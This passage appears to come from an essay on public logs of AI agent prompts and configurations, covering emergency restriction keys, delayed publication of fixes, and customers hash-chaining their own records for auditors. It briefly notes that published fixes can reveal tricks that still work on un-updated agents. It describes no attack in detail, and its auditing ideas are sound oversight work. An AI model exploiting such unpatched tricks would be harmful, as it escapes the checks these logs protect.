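Logging an urgent change need not delay it much, because a computer can add an entry and produce a proof quickly. Collecting several people's signatures takes longer, but an on-call engineer could skip that step if given a key that can only restrict the agent.

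If the log is unavailable during an emergency and agents refuse every change without a proof of logging, the vendor can't turn off a dangerous tool until the log recovers. Agents could instead accept a signed restriction immediately and expect the proof within, say, an hour. An intruder with the key could then disable tools for a while without leaving a public record, but could not loosen permissions this way.

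Publishing an emergency fix can also reveal the weakness it addresses. If a vendor adds an instruction against a particular trick, attackers who read it will learn that the trick works on agents that have not yet updated. The vendor can log a hash of the fix immediately and publish the text after most agents have updated. Until then, users must accept the change without being able to read it. A fixed deadline for publishing the text limits this secrecy, because outsiders can count the overdue entries.

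### What a logged prompt can't show

A public log would have shown Anthropic's 25-word limit on the day it went live, but its readers could hardly have predicted a decline that Anthropic's own early tests missed.

The same prompt can produce different behaviour when the vendor changes the model, so each log entry should identify the model and the other settings used with the prompt. The vendor could add its test results, although the log would only prove that the vendor published them, not that they are correct.

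The log is still useful alongside tests of behaviour. If a customer's weekly test shows a decline between two dates and the log has three entries for that period, the customer can test those three changes first. If the log covers every configuration and has no entries for the period, the customer can look at its own projects, tool servers and policy instead.

### A customer's own record

A customer can protect its own evidence without the vendor's cooperation. If it already saves an agent's prompt, tools, model and policy every day, it can hash each day's record together with the previous day's hash. Changing an old record would then change every hash after it.

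The company should send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor, once a week. In a dispute, it can then show that nobody has edited the records since the auditor received the hash. The hash doesn't prove that the records were accurate when they were made, and the records cover only the machines the company checked. But sending it costs almost nothing and gives the company stronger evidence than screenshots if a vendor denies making a change.
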